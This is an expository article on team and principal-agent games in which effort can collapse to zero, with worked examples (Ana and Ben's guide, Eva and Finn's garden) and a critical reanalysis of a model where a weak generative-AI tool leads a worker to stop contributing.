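# Zero-effort equilibria in team and principal-agent games with a substitute for effort

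## Shared output, effort costs and indifference

A team game models people who each decide how much work to put into a joint project and then share its output. A principal-agent game has a principal, who owns or commissions the work, and an agent, who does it for pay. Some of these games have a zero-effort equilibrium, an outcome in which members do nothing and none of them has a reason to start, given the others' choices. It often involves a substitute input, something that produces output in place of a member's effort at no cost to that member, such as a colleague's work, an outside donation or a machine. The idle members can even include one for whom working costs nothing.

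In the basic model, each member i picks an effort eᵢ, usually a number from 0 (no effort) to 1 (full effort). The efforts together produce an output Y, which we can think of as money. Member i receives a fraction αᵢ of Y, called the member's stake, and bears a cost cᵢ(eᵢ) that depends only on that member's own effort, so the payoff is αᵢY − cᵢ(eᵢ). *Collaborating with GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) uses this form with fixed stakes, including in a game between two workers with an AI tool.

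Effort is a hidden action, meaning that nobody can observe it, so any payment has to depend on Y. The term covers more than hard work. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applies it to a lawyer serving a client and a chief executive serving a board.

### A team of two

Suppose Ana and Ben write a walking guide and split the publisher's fee equally. The fee comes to €80 for each unit of effort that either of them puts in. An amount of effort e costs the person who makes it €50e² worth of lost evenings, so the first hours cost almost nothing and each extra hour costs more than the last. A cost function with this property is called convex.

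If Ana works a little more, the fee rises at a rate of 80 and she receives half of that, 40. Her cost rises at a rate of 100e. She stops where the two rates meet, at e = 0.4. In general the private condition is

αᵢ · dY/deᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ),

where dY/deᵢ is the extra output from a little more effort and cᵢ′(eᵢ) is its extra cost. What would be best for Ana and Ben together is different, because the half of the fee that goes to Ben is also a gain. The social condition leaves out the stake:

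dY/deᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ).

Here that gives 80 = 100e, or an effort of 0.8, twice what Ana chooses for herself.

| Ana's effort | Ben's effort | Fee | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | €64 | €24 | €24 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | €128 | €32 | €32 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | €96 | €40 | €16 |

Ana and Ben would both be better off if each chose 0.8, but either could then gain €8 by returning to 0.4 while the other stayed at 0.8. The pair (0.4, 0.4) is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no member gains by changing only their own. It is strict because any such change would leave the member who made it worse off.

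The problem is the size of each worker's stake. A worker who pays a fixed sum for the right to run a project, and then keeps everything it earns, has a stake of 1, so the private condition matches the social one. Holmström explains that such a worker chooses the efficient effort if they are risk-neutral (they care only about the average result). But Ana and Ben share the project's earnings, so they cannot both keep all of them.

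### Why no division of the output works

Holmström (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that if a rule always divides exactly the whole output among the team's members, the efficient efforts are not a Nash equilibrium. Ana and Ben therefore can't make those efforts an equilibrium by replacing the equal split with bonuses, thresholds or fines if their payments must still add up to the output.

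*Moral hazard in teams*, Border's 2004 lecture notes, lists the conditions. The team has more than one member. Output rises with each member's effort at a steady or falling rate, and the cost of effort rises at a steady or growing rate. Each member's payoff is money minus the cost of effort. At the efficient point, everyone works and the project is worth more than it costs.

The two marginal conditions give a quick argument that no rule for dividing the output leads every member to choose the efficient effort. For a member to choose it, their pay must rise by a full euro when output rises by a euro. With n members, total pay would have to rise by n euros, but it can rise by only one because the members divide only the output. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it assumes that pay varies smoothly with output, when the members could choose a rule under which pay jumps.

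The full proof does not need that assumption. If output falls slightly short of its level at the efficient efforts, any member could have caused the shortfall alone, and nobody can tell who did. The rule therefore has to cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by slacking. In the example, Ana can lower the fee from €128 to €127 by reducing her effort from 0.8 to 0.7875, which saves her about 99 cents in effort costs. Ben can do the same. To deter both, the rule must take at least that much from each, about €1.98 in all, but the fee has fallen by only €1. The same problem remains for smaller shortfalls. At the efficient point, extra effort costs as much as the output it adds, so each member's saving is close to the whole shortfall, and the n pay cuts needed add up to more than the shortfall.

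An outside principal changes this because they can take money away from the team. Suppose a principal pays Ana and Ben €60 each if the fee reaches €128, pays them nothing if it falls short, and keeps the rest. If Ben's effort is 0.8, Ana earns €60 for effort that costs her €32, and she loses the whole €60 if she slacks at all. The efficient efforts are now an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to Holmström's Nobel prize, calls this outsider a "budget breaker" and treats the result as one reason firms have outside owners.

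Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, names several awkward features of the remedy. After a near miss, Ana and Ben would like to cancel the contract and share the €127, so they need an outsider with an interest in enforcing it. But the outsider gains more when they fail, €127 rather than €8 in the example. The efficient outcome may also not be the only equilibrium. If Ben does nothing, Ana cannot reach the target alone, since her full effort brings in only €80, so she does nothing either. Zero effort by both is then a strict equilibrium.

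Later work found limits to the theorem, which assumes that payoffs are linear in money. Rasmusen shows that members who dislike risk enough, or who have enough to lose, can reach efficiency while still dividing everything, if a shortfall triggers a lottery in which one randomly chosen member pays a penalty to the others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites work from the early 1990s showing that members can often get close to efficient effort without an outsider, by aiming at a slightly different set of efforts that makes a cheat easier to identify. The theorem also assumes a single measure of output. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the research network CEPR, finds that efficient balanced schemes generally exist if and only if the number of separate output measures exceeds the total number of effort dimensions divided by n − 1, where n is the number of members.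 Three members with one kind of effort each would need two measures, and Ana and Ben would need three. With only one measure the condition always fails, which is consistent with Holmström's theorem.

None of this helps an ordinary partnership that observes only total output and whose members value each euro equally. Such a partnership gets too little effort, but not necessarily none. In the first version of the guide, Ana and Ben always do some work because the first bit has almost no effort cost and earns each of them something. Zero effort requires a different cost function or a different way of combining their work.

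### When one member's effort depends on the other's

Suppose Ana writes the text and Ben draws the maps, and a guide with only one of the two is worthless. The fee is now €160 times the product of their efforts, and effort has a linear cost of €40 per unit. An extra unit of Ana's effort brings her €80 times Ben's effort. She should therefore exert full effort if Ben exerts more than half of his maximum, and none if he exerts less. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

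This leaves two strict equilibria. In one, both work fully and earn €40 each, and in the other, both do nothing and earn nothing. In a third equilibrium, at exactly one half each, neither gains or loses by changing only their own choice.

Efforts like these are complements, because one member's work raises the return to the other's. Börgers (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, defines this formally as "increasing differences", meaning that the gain from choosing more rather than less never shrinks when others choose more. Under mild conditions, this property guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists and that there is a largest one, in which every member's effort is at least as high as in any other. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that in their games no member is worse off in the largest equilibrium than in a lower one, and they use the largest as their prediction.

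That is the modeller's choice, though, since the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect Ana and Ben at the top rather than the bottom. Börgers presents a small game with two equilibria, one giving each player a payoff of 1 and the other a payoff of 2, and defends the worse one as perfectly reasonable.

Efforts are strategic substitutes when one member's work lowers the return to the other's. If Ana and Ben proofread the same pages, each mistake Ana catches leaves one fewer for Ben to find. In a two-player example from Börgers, a player's best reply falls by half a unit for each unit of effort the other player adds, until it reaches zero. A member may therefore be idle because the other works hard or because the other is idle too, and an observer who sees only that member cannot tell which.

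In the text-and-maps example, suppose Ben enjoys drawing so much that his effort cost is zero. Full effort is then weakly dominant for him, meaning that it is never worse than the alternatives, whatever Ana does, and sometimes better. If Ana writes anything, Ben earns more by drawing more maps. But if she writes nothing, his maps are worth nothing, and he gets zero however many he draws. As long as he draws no more than half of them, Ana has no reason to write. There is therefore a range of equilibria in which Ana writes nothing and Ben draws anywhere from none to half of the maps.

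Trembling-hand reasoning keeps only those equilibria in which each choice would still be a best response if the other players occasionally made mistakes. It removes the whole band of equilibria here, because even a tiny chance that Ana writes a page gives Ben a reason to draw every map. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 2* that strict equilibria always pass this test. The test can exclude an equilibrium only if some player has another choice that is equally good.

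### Three reasons for zero effort

Doing nothing can be a best response for different reasons, and some of them support a firmer prediction than others. Under the original fee, each unit of effort from either person brings in €80, which the two split equally, so the person who does the work earns €40 per unit.

**The gain is below the cost.** If effort costs a flat €50 per unit, Ana loses €10 on every unit she puts in, whatever Ben does. Zero is her only best response, and (0, 0) is a strict equilibrium. This equilibrium is wasteful, since each unit would have produced €80 for the two of them at a cost of €50. The prediction is the same at a cost of €45 or €60.

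**The gain and the cost are exactly equal.** If effort costs €40 per unit, Ana's own effort cancels out of her payoff, which is €40 times Ben's effort. A player is indifferent when two or more effort levels give them the same payoff. Here all of Ana's effort levels do, so each is a best response. The same is true of Ben, so every pair of efforts is a Nash equilibrium, and the fee could be anything from nothing to €160. Ana and Ben are each indifferent only to their own effort, and both would much prefer the fee to be €160.

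Efforts across a range are equally good only if gain and cost match all the way along it. The equality in the private condition is different. In the first example, Ana's gain and cost matched only at 0.4, and a step in either direction would have left her with less money.

**The gain and the cost are both zero.** Ben's effort on the maps costs him nothing, and when Ana writes no text, it doesn't change the result either. Full effort is then as good a reply for him as none.

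A whole range of efforts can be best responses only in the two cases of indifference. In those cases, "members exert no effort" means that they might exert none. Zero effort is consistent with the model, but so are other efforts, so selecting zero requires a convention, a tie-breaking rule, or the modeller's preference for that equilibrium over the rest.

A result that depends on an exact tie therefore needs testing with slightly different numbers. If the cost is €39 instead of €40, the only equilibrium is full effort by both, and if it is €41, the only equilibrium is no effort by either. Nobody knows the cost of a lost evening to the nearest euro, so the wide range of equilibria at exactly €40 describes almost no real team. Börgers gives conditions under which the limit of equilibria, as payoffs approach some value, is also an equilibrium at that value. But an equilibrium can exist at the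 exact value without any similar equilibrium at nearby values. A strict equilibrium avoids this problem because, as Wolitzky notes, it survives any sufficiently small change in payoffs.

The direction of the change matters just as much when the tie comes from free effort. Suppose drawing all the maps costs Ben one cent. If Ana is idle, he strictly prefers to do nothing, so joint idleness becomes a strict equilibrium, alongside the equilibrium in which both work fully. Suppose instead that he gets one cent's worth of pleasure from a full set of maps, whether or not anyone prints them. Then he always draws them all, so Ana gains by writing and joint idleness is no longer an equilibrium. Work is rarely completely free, which favours the first case, but people sometimes enjoy their work, and a cent's worth of enjoyment is enough for the second.

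## A costless worker, a costly worker and a tool that barely helps

The central example in Taitler and Ben-Porat contains both kinds of indifference, the one where gain and cost are equal and the one where both are zero. Two workers share the output of a project. Effort is costless for worker 1 and costly for worker 2, and an AI tool can do a small part of worker 2's job. In the equilibria the paper compares, worker 2 gives full effort without the tool and none with it. If the tool can do a tenth of the job, output falls by 90%.

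The collapse occurs only if worker 2 was close to indifferent before the tool became available and the team would otherwise have reached the best of several equilibria.

### The workers' side of the model

The model also has a manager who chooses the team, but here the team is fixed. Each worker i chooses an effort eᵢ between 0 and 1 and whether to use the tool (gᵢ = 1) or not (gᵢ = 0). Using the tool costs nothing. The worker's contribution sᵢ(eᵢ, gᵢ) depends on both choices and never falls when the worker puts in more effort or uses the tool. The contributions combine into the shared benefit F, which replaces the output Y in the basic payoff.

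F is a weighted sum of products of contributions, with no negative weights. In 3s₁ + 2s₂ + 4s₁s₂, for example, the first two terms represent work that is useful on its own, and the third represents work that is useful only in combination, like the visible part of a program and the server behind it. Since no weight is negative, one worker's contribution never lowers the return to another's, so efforts are complements. This excludes teams like the two proofreaders who check the same pages. The only substitution is between a worker's own effort and the tool.

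Taitler and Ben-Porat compare a game in which nobody can use the tool with one in which everybody must use it. Making the tool mandatory matters little, because using a free tool that never lowers a contribution is a weakly dominant choice.

### Every equilibrium, with and without the tool

In the example, each worker has a stake of 0.25 and the manager keeps the other half. The shared benefit is F = 4s₁s₂, so the project is worth nothing if either contribution is zero. Worker 1 contributes s₁ = e₁ at no cost. Worker 2 contributes s₂ = √(e₂ + εg₂) at a cost of √e₂, where ε is a small positive number. The tool is therefore equivalent to ε units of costless effort by worker 2.

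A stake of 0.25 in a benefit of 4s₁s₂ is worth s₁s₂, so without the tool the payoffs are

worker 1: e₁√e₂

worker 2: e₁√e₂ − √e₂ = (e₁ − 1)√e₂.

If worker 1 holds back at all, worker 2 loses by working and chooses zero. If worker 1 gives full effort, worker 2's gain equals the cost at every level of effort, and all levels are equally good. Worker 1, for their part, wants to give full effort whenever worker 2 does anything, and is indifferent when worker 2 does nothing. The equilibria are therefore

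- (1, e₂) for every e₂ from 0 to 1, and
- (e₁, 0) for every e₁ from 0 to 1.

Taitler and Ben-Porat list only the first family. They treat full effort as dominant for worker 1, but it is only weakly dominant, like Ben's free drawing of the maps. The second family includes (0, 0), where even worker 1, whose effort is costless, does nothing.

With the tool, the payoffs become e₁√(e₂ + ε) for worker 1 and e₁√(e₂ + ε) − √e₂ for worker 2. Worker 1 now gains from effort even if worker 2 is idle, because the tool keeps √(e₂ + ε) above zero. Worker 2 loses by working, whatever worker 1 does. The only equilibrium left is (1, 0), and it is strict.

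The table shows the outcomes for efforts of 0 and 1 when ε = 0.01. Each pair of payoffs gives worker 1's first.

| Worker 1's effort | Worker 2's effort | Output, no tool | Payoffs, no tool | Output, tool | Payoffs, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, −1 | 0 | 0, −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 1, 0 | 4.02 | 1.005, 0.005 |

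Without the tool, worker 1 is indifferent when worker 2 is idle, and worker 2 is indifferent when worker 1 works fully. The tool breaks these ties by giving worker 1 a reason to work and worker 2 a reason not to.

If worker 2 can leave the tool off, there is again an equilibrium in which neither person works and the tool stays off. Worker 1 has no input from worker 2 or the tool to multiply, and worker 2 gains nothing from turning on the tool while worker 1 is idle. This equilibrium is fragile, because any chance that worker 1 works gives worker 2 a reason to turn the tool on.

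### Why so little help removes the reason to work

The square roots explain this. Worker 2's first hundredth of a unit of effort costs √0.01 = 0.1. Without the tool, it also adds 0.1 to the contribution, so worker 2 breaks even when worker 1 works fully. With the tool at ε = 0.01, the same effort still costs 0.1 but raises the contribution only from √0.01 to √0.02, a gain of about 0.04, because the tool has already replaced the first bit of effort, which adds the most. Full effort also falls short, since it adds 0.905 and costs 1.

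This result depends on how the tool enters worker 2's contribution. If the tool instead adds a fixed amount to what worker 2 does, then s₂ = √e₂ + 0.1 when it is on. An idle worker 2 still contributes 0.1, as before, but the tool no longer changes the return to effort. Worker 2 therefore remains indifferent when worker 1 works fully, and (1, 1) is still an equilibrium, now with an output of 4.4. An equally powerful tool can thus leave the largest equilibrium intact, provided it does not replace the work that worker 2 would do first.

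Taitler and Ben-Porat give the same intuition in terms of the worker's marginal contribution, which is what a little more effort adds. It also applies to people who work alone. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a single worker with a constant cost per unit of effort, where each extra unit adds less output than the last. As the AI becomes more proficient, the worker does less, and above some threshold does nothing. In another version, output rises linearly with effort up to a ceiling, and effort jumps when the AI's reliability passes (β − γ)/β, where β is what a unit of effort produces and γ is what it costs. If effort produces twice what it costs, the jump comes at a reliability of one half.

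In the two-worker example, once worker 1 is certain to work, worker 2 faces a one-person problem of this kind. The team game differs from the one-person problem in that it had other equilibria without the tool.

### How weak the tool is

Proposition 3.6 in Taitler and Ben-Porat states that, for any ε above zero, a tool that changes contributions by at most ε can move a worker from full effort to none. The example doesn't quite fit this statement, because the tool raises an idle worker 2's contribution from 0 to √ε, which is more than ε whenever ε is below 1. At ε = 0.01, the tool alone supplies 0.1, a tenth of what worker 2 supplies at full effort, but it adds only 0.005 on top of full effort. It is therefore almost useless to someone who is already working hard, but somewhat more useful as a replacement for someone who isn't.

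The problem is easy to fix by replacing ε with ε² under the square root. The tool then never adds more than ε, and every step of the argument still works.

Taitler and Ben-Porat define the "price of Generativity" as output without the tool divided by output with it, taking the largest equilibrium in each case. In the example this is 4 divided by 4√ε, or 1/√ε, which is 10 when ε = 0.01. Proposition 3.7 is stated as an upper bound, with the ratio less than 1/√ε, but its proof shows that the two are equal. An upper bound would not establish any damage, because a harmless tool, with a ratio of 1, also satisfies it when ε is below 1. Taitler and Ben-Porat need to show that the ratio can be arbitrarily large. The ratio in the repaired example is larger, at 1/ε, so a tool that adds at most 0.01 to any contribution can divide output by 100.

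### Away from the exact tie

To see what happens with other numbers, let worker 2's payoff be

m·e₁√(e₂ + ε) − √e₂.

Here m is what worker 2 earns from full effort per unit of cost, when worker 1 works fully and there is no tool. In the original example, m = 1. With the same project, m is four times worker 2's stake, so a stake of 0.2625 gives m = 1.05.

If m is below 1, worker 2 never works even without the tool, so output without it is zero in every equilibrium and the tool can only raise it. If m is above 1, (1, 1) is a strict equilibrium without the tool. Zero-effort equilibria also exist, because worker 2 is willing to stay idle as long as worker 1's effort is at most 1/m, and worker 1 is indifferent among all effort levels when worker 2 is idle.

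With the tool, worker 1 always works fully. As worker 2's effort rises from zero, their payoff first falls and then, if m is above 1, may rise again, so the best choice is either no effort or full effort. No effort gives m√ε and full effort gives m√(1 + ε) − 1. Full effort is at least as good when

m ≥ 1/(√(1 + ε) − √ε) = √(1 + ε) + √ε.

At ε = 0.01 the threshold is 1.105. For any m between 1 and 1.105, the tool causes the collapse without relying on a tie. At m = 1.05, for instance, worker 2 earns 0.05 by working fully without the tool. With the tool, they earn 0.105 by doing nothing and about 0.055 by working, so they stop working and output falls from 4 to 0.4.

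The collapse therefore still happens if the numbers change, but if the tool is weak, they can change only slightly. Rearranging the formula gives the tool that is just strong enough to stop a given worker from making any effort. On its own, this tool must supply (m − 1/m)/2, where worker 2's full effort without the tool supplies 1.

| Return to full effort per unit of cost (m) | Share of the job the tool must be able to do alone |
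|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.0% |
| 1.05 | 4.9% |
| 1.10 | 9.5% |
| 1.50 | 41.7% |
| 2.00 | 75.0% |

A tool that can do 1% of the job stops someone from working only if their effort was returning at most about 1% more than it cost. Someone whose effort returns twice its cost keeps working until the tool can do three quarters of the job. Proposition 3.6 allows the team to be chosen after the tool, so it shows that for every tool, however weak, some team is vulnerable. It doesn't show that any particular team is vulnerable to every weak tool, and among the teams considered here that is true only at m = 1. Taitler's summary of the result in *Economics of Content Creation With Generative AI* (2026) correctly says only that some employees "may instead adopt GenAI without contributing effort".

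A small increase in worker 2's stake, from 0.25 to 0.28, prevents the collapse. It raises m to 1.12, which is above the threshold at ε = 0.01, so worker 2 works fully. The manager then keeps 47% of 4.02, about 1.89, instead of half of 0.4, which is 0.2. The collapse therefore depends on fixed stakes, as Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge when they name the choice of stakes as a subject for future work.

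The tool can reduce output to zero if worker 1's effort is also costly. Suppose worker 1's effort costs a flat 0.2 per unit and m is 1.05. Without the tool, both working fully is still a strict equilibrium, in which worker 1 earns 0.8. With the tool at ε = 0.01, worker 2 stops as before. Worker 1's effort then brings in only 0.1 per unit, less than its cost, so worker 1 stops too. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), and output is zero. In the original example, some output remains with the tool only because worker 1's effort is free or nearly free.

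### Which equilibrium the team would have reached

With the tool, there is one equilibrium to consider, and its output is 0.4. Without the tool there are many, with outputs ranging from 0 to 4 when m = 1, so whether the tool helps depends on which of them it replaces. It lowers output if worker 2's effort would otherwise be above 0.01 and raises it if that effort would be below 0.01. Taitler and Ben-Porat compare the tool with the largest equilibrium, (1, 1), and find that output falls from 4 to 0.4. Compared with the worst equilibrium, the tool raises output from 0 to 0.4.

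In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) proved that in any game with complementary choices where every player gains when the others do more, the largest equilibrium is the best for everyone and the smallest is the worst.

Taitler and Ben-Porat add that any two equilibria can be ranked, with every effort in one at least as high as in the other, but complementarity does not guarantee this. Suppose Ana and Ben write one walking guide, Carla and Dan write another, and the four split all the fees equally. Each guide needs both of its authors and earns €320 times the product of their efforts, and effort costs €40 per unit. Each unit of effort then adds €80 to an author's quarter share if their partner works fully and nothing if the partner is idle. In one strict equilibrium Ana and Ben work fully while Carla and Dan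 do nothing, and in another Carla and Dan work fully while Ana and Ben do nothing, so the two equilibria cannot be ranked.

In general, the equilibria form a complete lattice, as Yu (2024) shows under broad conditions in *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games*. This means that any group of equilibria has a lowest equilibrium at or above all of them and a highest one at or below all of them. In the example of the two guides, these are full effort by all four authors and no effort by anyone. Ranking all the equilibria requires further conditions. According to Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, if the players are interchangeable, each chooses a single number and the complementarity is strict, then all players make the same choice in every equilibrium, so the equilibria can all be ranked. The mistake does not affect Propositions 3.5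 to 3.7, which use only the largest equilibrium.

Milgrom and Roberts also warn that the highest and lowest possible choices may both be equilibria, in which case their bounds exclude nothing. This happens without the tool, where (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both equilibria and a team that starts idle or at full effort can stay there. With the tool there is a single equilibrium, and their results imply that a wide range of learning processes lead to it from any starting point.

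Two common arguments for expecting a good equilibrium fail when m is exactly 1. The first is that people avoid weakly dominated choices, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Without the tool, worker 2 never earns more than zero by working and loses if worker 1 holds back, so every positive effort is weakly dominated by no effort. Worker 2 therefore makes a weakly dominated choice in the benchmark equilibrium. Sobel (2019), in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, notes that the largest equilibrium can involve such choices, although in typical models it does not.

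The order of removing dominated choices matters too. Suppose efforts can only be 0 or 1. If we first remove effort 0 for worker 1, worker 2 becomes indifferent, and both (1, 0) and (1, 1) remain. If we first remove effort 1 for worker 2, (0, 0) and (1, 0) remain. If we remove both at once, only (1, 0) remains. Sobel cites a condition under which the order doesn't matter: whenever one player is indifferent between two choices, the others must be indifferent between them too. The condition fails here because, when worker 1 works, worker 2 is indifferent about working but worker 1 cares a lot whether worker 2 works.

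The second argument is that the workers could talk. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024), a study of incentive contracts for teams, argues that communication makes an equilibrium implausible if another one leaves every agent strictly better off. But at m = 1, worker 2 earns zero in every equilibrium without the tool. Worker 1 prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), but worker 2 is indifferent between them.

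Both arguments hold once m is slightly above 1. At m = 1.05, worker 2 earns 0.05 in (1, 1) and nothing in the zero-effort equilibria, so both workers prefer (1, 1) and would agree on it. Worker 2's effort is also no longer dominated, and removing idleness for worker 1 leaves (1, 1) as the only outcome. A stake of 0.2625 would therefore have been a more convincing example than 0.25, because it produces the same collapse without making the benchmark depend on worker 2's indifference.

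A cautious manager might still judge the team by its worst equilibrium. By that standard, the tool helps at every value of m, and it helps a lot above the threshold. At m = 1.2 and ε = 0.01, for example, a team without the tool may work fully or produce nothing. With the tool, worker 1 works because there is always something to multiply, worker 2 works because worker 1 does, and full effort by both is the only equilibrium.

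Managers can get the same effect with money. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes Eyal Winter's result on teams with increasing returns, in which the best scheme that leaves no bad equilibrium treats even identical workers differently. The first worker is paid enough to work even if no one else does, and each later worker is paid enough to work if the earlier ones do. In the example, the tool gives worker 1 the incentive to work alone, and the manager pays nothing for it.

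### Less output, more surplus

Proposition 3.5 is a more modest result: access to the tool can lower one worker's total contribution, including the tool's part, without raising anyone else's. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove it with a different example, in which effort is costly for both workers and the tool is much stronger. Each worker has a stake of 0.3. The shared benefit is 8s₁s₂, with s₁ = √e₁ and s₂ = √(e₂ + 0.2g₂). The cost of effort is ln(1 + e₁) for worker 1 and 3 ln(1 + e₂) for worker 2.

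In the largest equilibrium without the tool, the efforts are (1, 0.25). With the tool, they are (1, 0), because worker 2's first bit of effort now brings them about 2.68 per unit but costs 3 per unit, so they rely on the tool instead. This is not a near-tie, and worker 2 would need a stake above about 0.335 to put in any effort.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 |
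| Output | 4.00 | 3.58 |
| Worker 1's payoff | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Worker 2's payoff | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Manager's payoff | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| Total surplus | 2.64 | 2.88 |

The tool's effect here also depends on which equilibrium the team would play without it. Without the tool, (0, 0) is a strict equilibrium, because either worker's effort is wasted if the other does nothing, and a third equilibrium lies at roughly (0.78, 0.17). With the tool, (1, 0) is the only equilibrium, so a team that was at (0, 0) would see its output rise to 3.58.

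The tool raises total surplus, which is output minus the cost of everyone's effort, even compared with the largest equilibrium. Taitler and Ben-Porat are right that output and the manager's payoff both fall, but when worker 2 stops working, the group loses 0.42 of output and saves 0.67 in effort costs. Worker 2 gains more than worker 1 and the manager together lose, so in principle worker 2 could compensate both, although the model has no such transfers. In the main example, by contrast, surplus falls along with output, from 3 to 0.4 at m = 1 and ε = 0.01.

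Worker 2's idleness still reduces total surplus in the second example. Had worker 2 kept working at 0.25 with the tool on, output would have been 5.37 and total surplus 4.00. The tool would be worth 1.37 to the group if effort were unchanged, but worker 2's idleness reduces that gain by 1.12.

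## Voluntary contributions to a common fund under different cost functions

In the two-worker game, the workers' contributions multiply, and worker 2's cost function is concave, meaning each extra unit of effort costs less than the last. To isolate the effect of the cost function, suppose instead that contributions add up, as money does in a common fund. The substitute input is then an outside amount added to the members' contributions.

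### One member and the shape of the cost

One member chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and an outside amount ε is added at no cost to the member. The member keeps the whole output, √(e + ε), and bears a cost c(e). The table compares ε = 0 with ε = 0.01.

| Cost of effort | Effort, ε = 0 | Effort, ε = 0.01 | Output, ε = 0 | Output, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √e (concave) | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.100 |
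| e (linear) | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| e² (convex) | 0.397 | 0.394 | 0.630 | 0.635 |

With the cost √e, this is the problem worker 2 faces in Taitler and Ben-Porat's example when worker 1 works fully. The help breaks the tie between effort levels, so effort can drop from 1 to 0.

With the linear cost, the member works until a little more effort adds only as much output as it costs, which happens when e + ε = 0.25. Because this total is fixed, the member reduces effort by the full 0.01 that the substitute provides. Output stays the same, and the member is better off by 0.01.

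With the convex cost, the member also cuts back, but each cut lowers the marginal cost of effort. The member stops after cutting about a third of the hundredth, and output rises.

One formula covers these responses. Let B be the benefit from total effort. At a best choice strictly between 0 and 1, B′(e + ε) = c′(e), and differentiating this condition gives

de/dε = −|B″| / (|B″| + c″).

Here |B″| is the rate at which the marginal benefit falls, and c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises. When the outside amount increases, effort falls by the same amount if c″ is zero, by less if c″ is positive, and by more if c″ is negative. In the last case, increasing the outside amount lowers output.

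A mildly concave cost, e^(3/4), gives an example of this last case without a tie. Without help, the member has a single best effort of 0.198. At ε = 0.01, that effort falls by about twice the amount of help, to 0.177, and output falls from 0.444 to 0.432. At ε = 1/27 (about 0.037), efforts of 1/9 and 0 are equally good, and above that level the member does nothing. Output halves at the jump, from 0.385 to 0.192. A concave cost is therefore enough to make effort collapse, even if contributions don't multiply one another and the member isn't indifferent between two efforts at the start, but this takes more help than in the example with the exact tie.

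Effort can also reach zero with the linear cost, once ε rises to 0.25, but output never drops before then. With the cost e², effort never reaches zero.

### Who contributes when several people benefit

Suppose two neighbours, Eva and Finn, look after a shared garden. If the garden gets *G* hours of work, each of them gets a benefit of 2√*G*. This is a public benefit, since Eva's enjoyment takes nothing away from Finn's. *G* is the sum of Eva's hours, Finn's hours and the *a* hours worked by a gardener whom the council pays. An hour of work costs Eva 0.5 and Finn 1.

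An extra hour is worth 1/√G to each of them. Eva is therefore willing to work until the total reaches 4, and Finn only until it reaches 1. Without the council's gardener, the only equilibrium is for Eva to work four hours and Finn none. Finn strictly prefers not to work, because at a total of 4 the burden of more work would be twice its benefit to him. His payoff is 4 and Eva's is 2. Their combined payoff would be highest if Eva worked 16 hours, because each hour benefits both.

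Eva works one hour less for every hour the gardener works. She stops when he works four hours (a = 4), so the garden gets more work than before only if he works longer than that.

The results would be the same if the garden earned 4√G in money and the two members split it equally. If a third member joined, Eva would still want a total of four hours when the benefit is public, but her share of the money would fall to (4/3)√G, and she would then want a total of only about 1.8 hours.

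If an hour costs Finn 0.5 as well, any division of the four hours between him and Eva is an equilibrium. Each of these equilibria is strict. If Finn works one hour, for example, Eva strictly prefers three to any other amount. But a small difference in cost leaves only one equilibrium. If Eva's cost falls to 0.49, she wants a total of 4.16 hours and Finn wants only 4, so she does all the work. Strict equilibria always remain equilibria after small changes in payoffs when each player has finitely many choices, but Eva and Finn can adjust their work by any amount. If they could work only whole hours, two hours each would still be an equilibrium.

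There is also no largest equilibrium to select. Eva's and Finn's efforts are strategic substitutes, so Finn works less in any equilibrium where Eva works more.

If costs are convex instead, both Eva and Finn contribute. Suppose working e hours costs ke²/2, where k is 0.5 for Eva and 1 for Finn. An extra hour costs each of them k times the hours they already work, so Eva works 2/√G hours and Finn works 1/√G. The table shows both versions.

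| Outside hours (a) | Linear costs: Eva, Finn | Total | Convex costs: Eva, Finn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0 | 4 | 1.39, 0.69 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 3, 0 | 4 | 1.20, 0.60 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 4 | 0.87, 0.43 | 5.30 |

Both neighbours, Eva and Finn, contribute, and four outside hours reduce their combined work only from 2.08 hours to 1.30. They never stop completely, however many outside hours are added, because the first minute of work is almost no burden and always benefits the garden a little. The equilibrium is unique for any number of outside hours a. As the total G rises, the hours that Eva and Finn would contribute fall, so those hours plus a can equal G at only one point.

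With concave costs, a small donation can reduce total work much more. Let each neighbour work at most one hour, with e hours costing 1.9√e. If Finn is idle, Eva works the full hour, which brings her a benefit of 2 at a cost of 1.9. If she works, Finn would gain only 0.83 from adding an hour, so he stays idle. There is also an equilibrium in which Finn works and Eva is idle, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two occurs. Now let the gardener contribute 0.01 hours. An idle neighbour then gets a benefit of 0.2, while working a full hour would leave a net benefit of only 0.11. Both stay idle, and total work falls from 1 hour to 0.01.

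### A member who can contribute at no cost

Eva's benefit, 2√G, always rises with more work, so if work costs her nothing, she gives all the time she has, whatever Finn and the gardener do. Because contributions add up, hers are more valuable when another member is idle. In the two-worker game, by contrast, worker 2's idleness makes worker 1's free effort useless.

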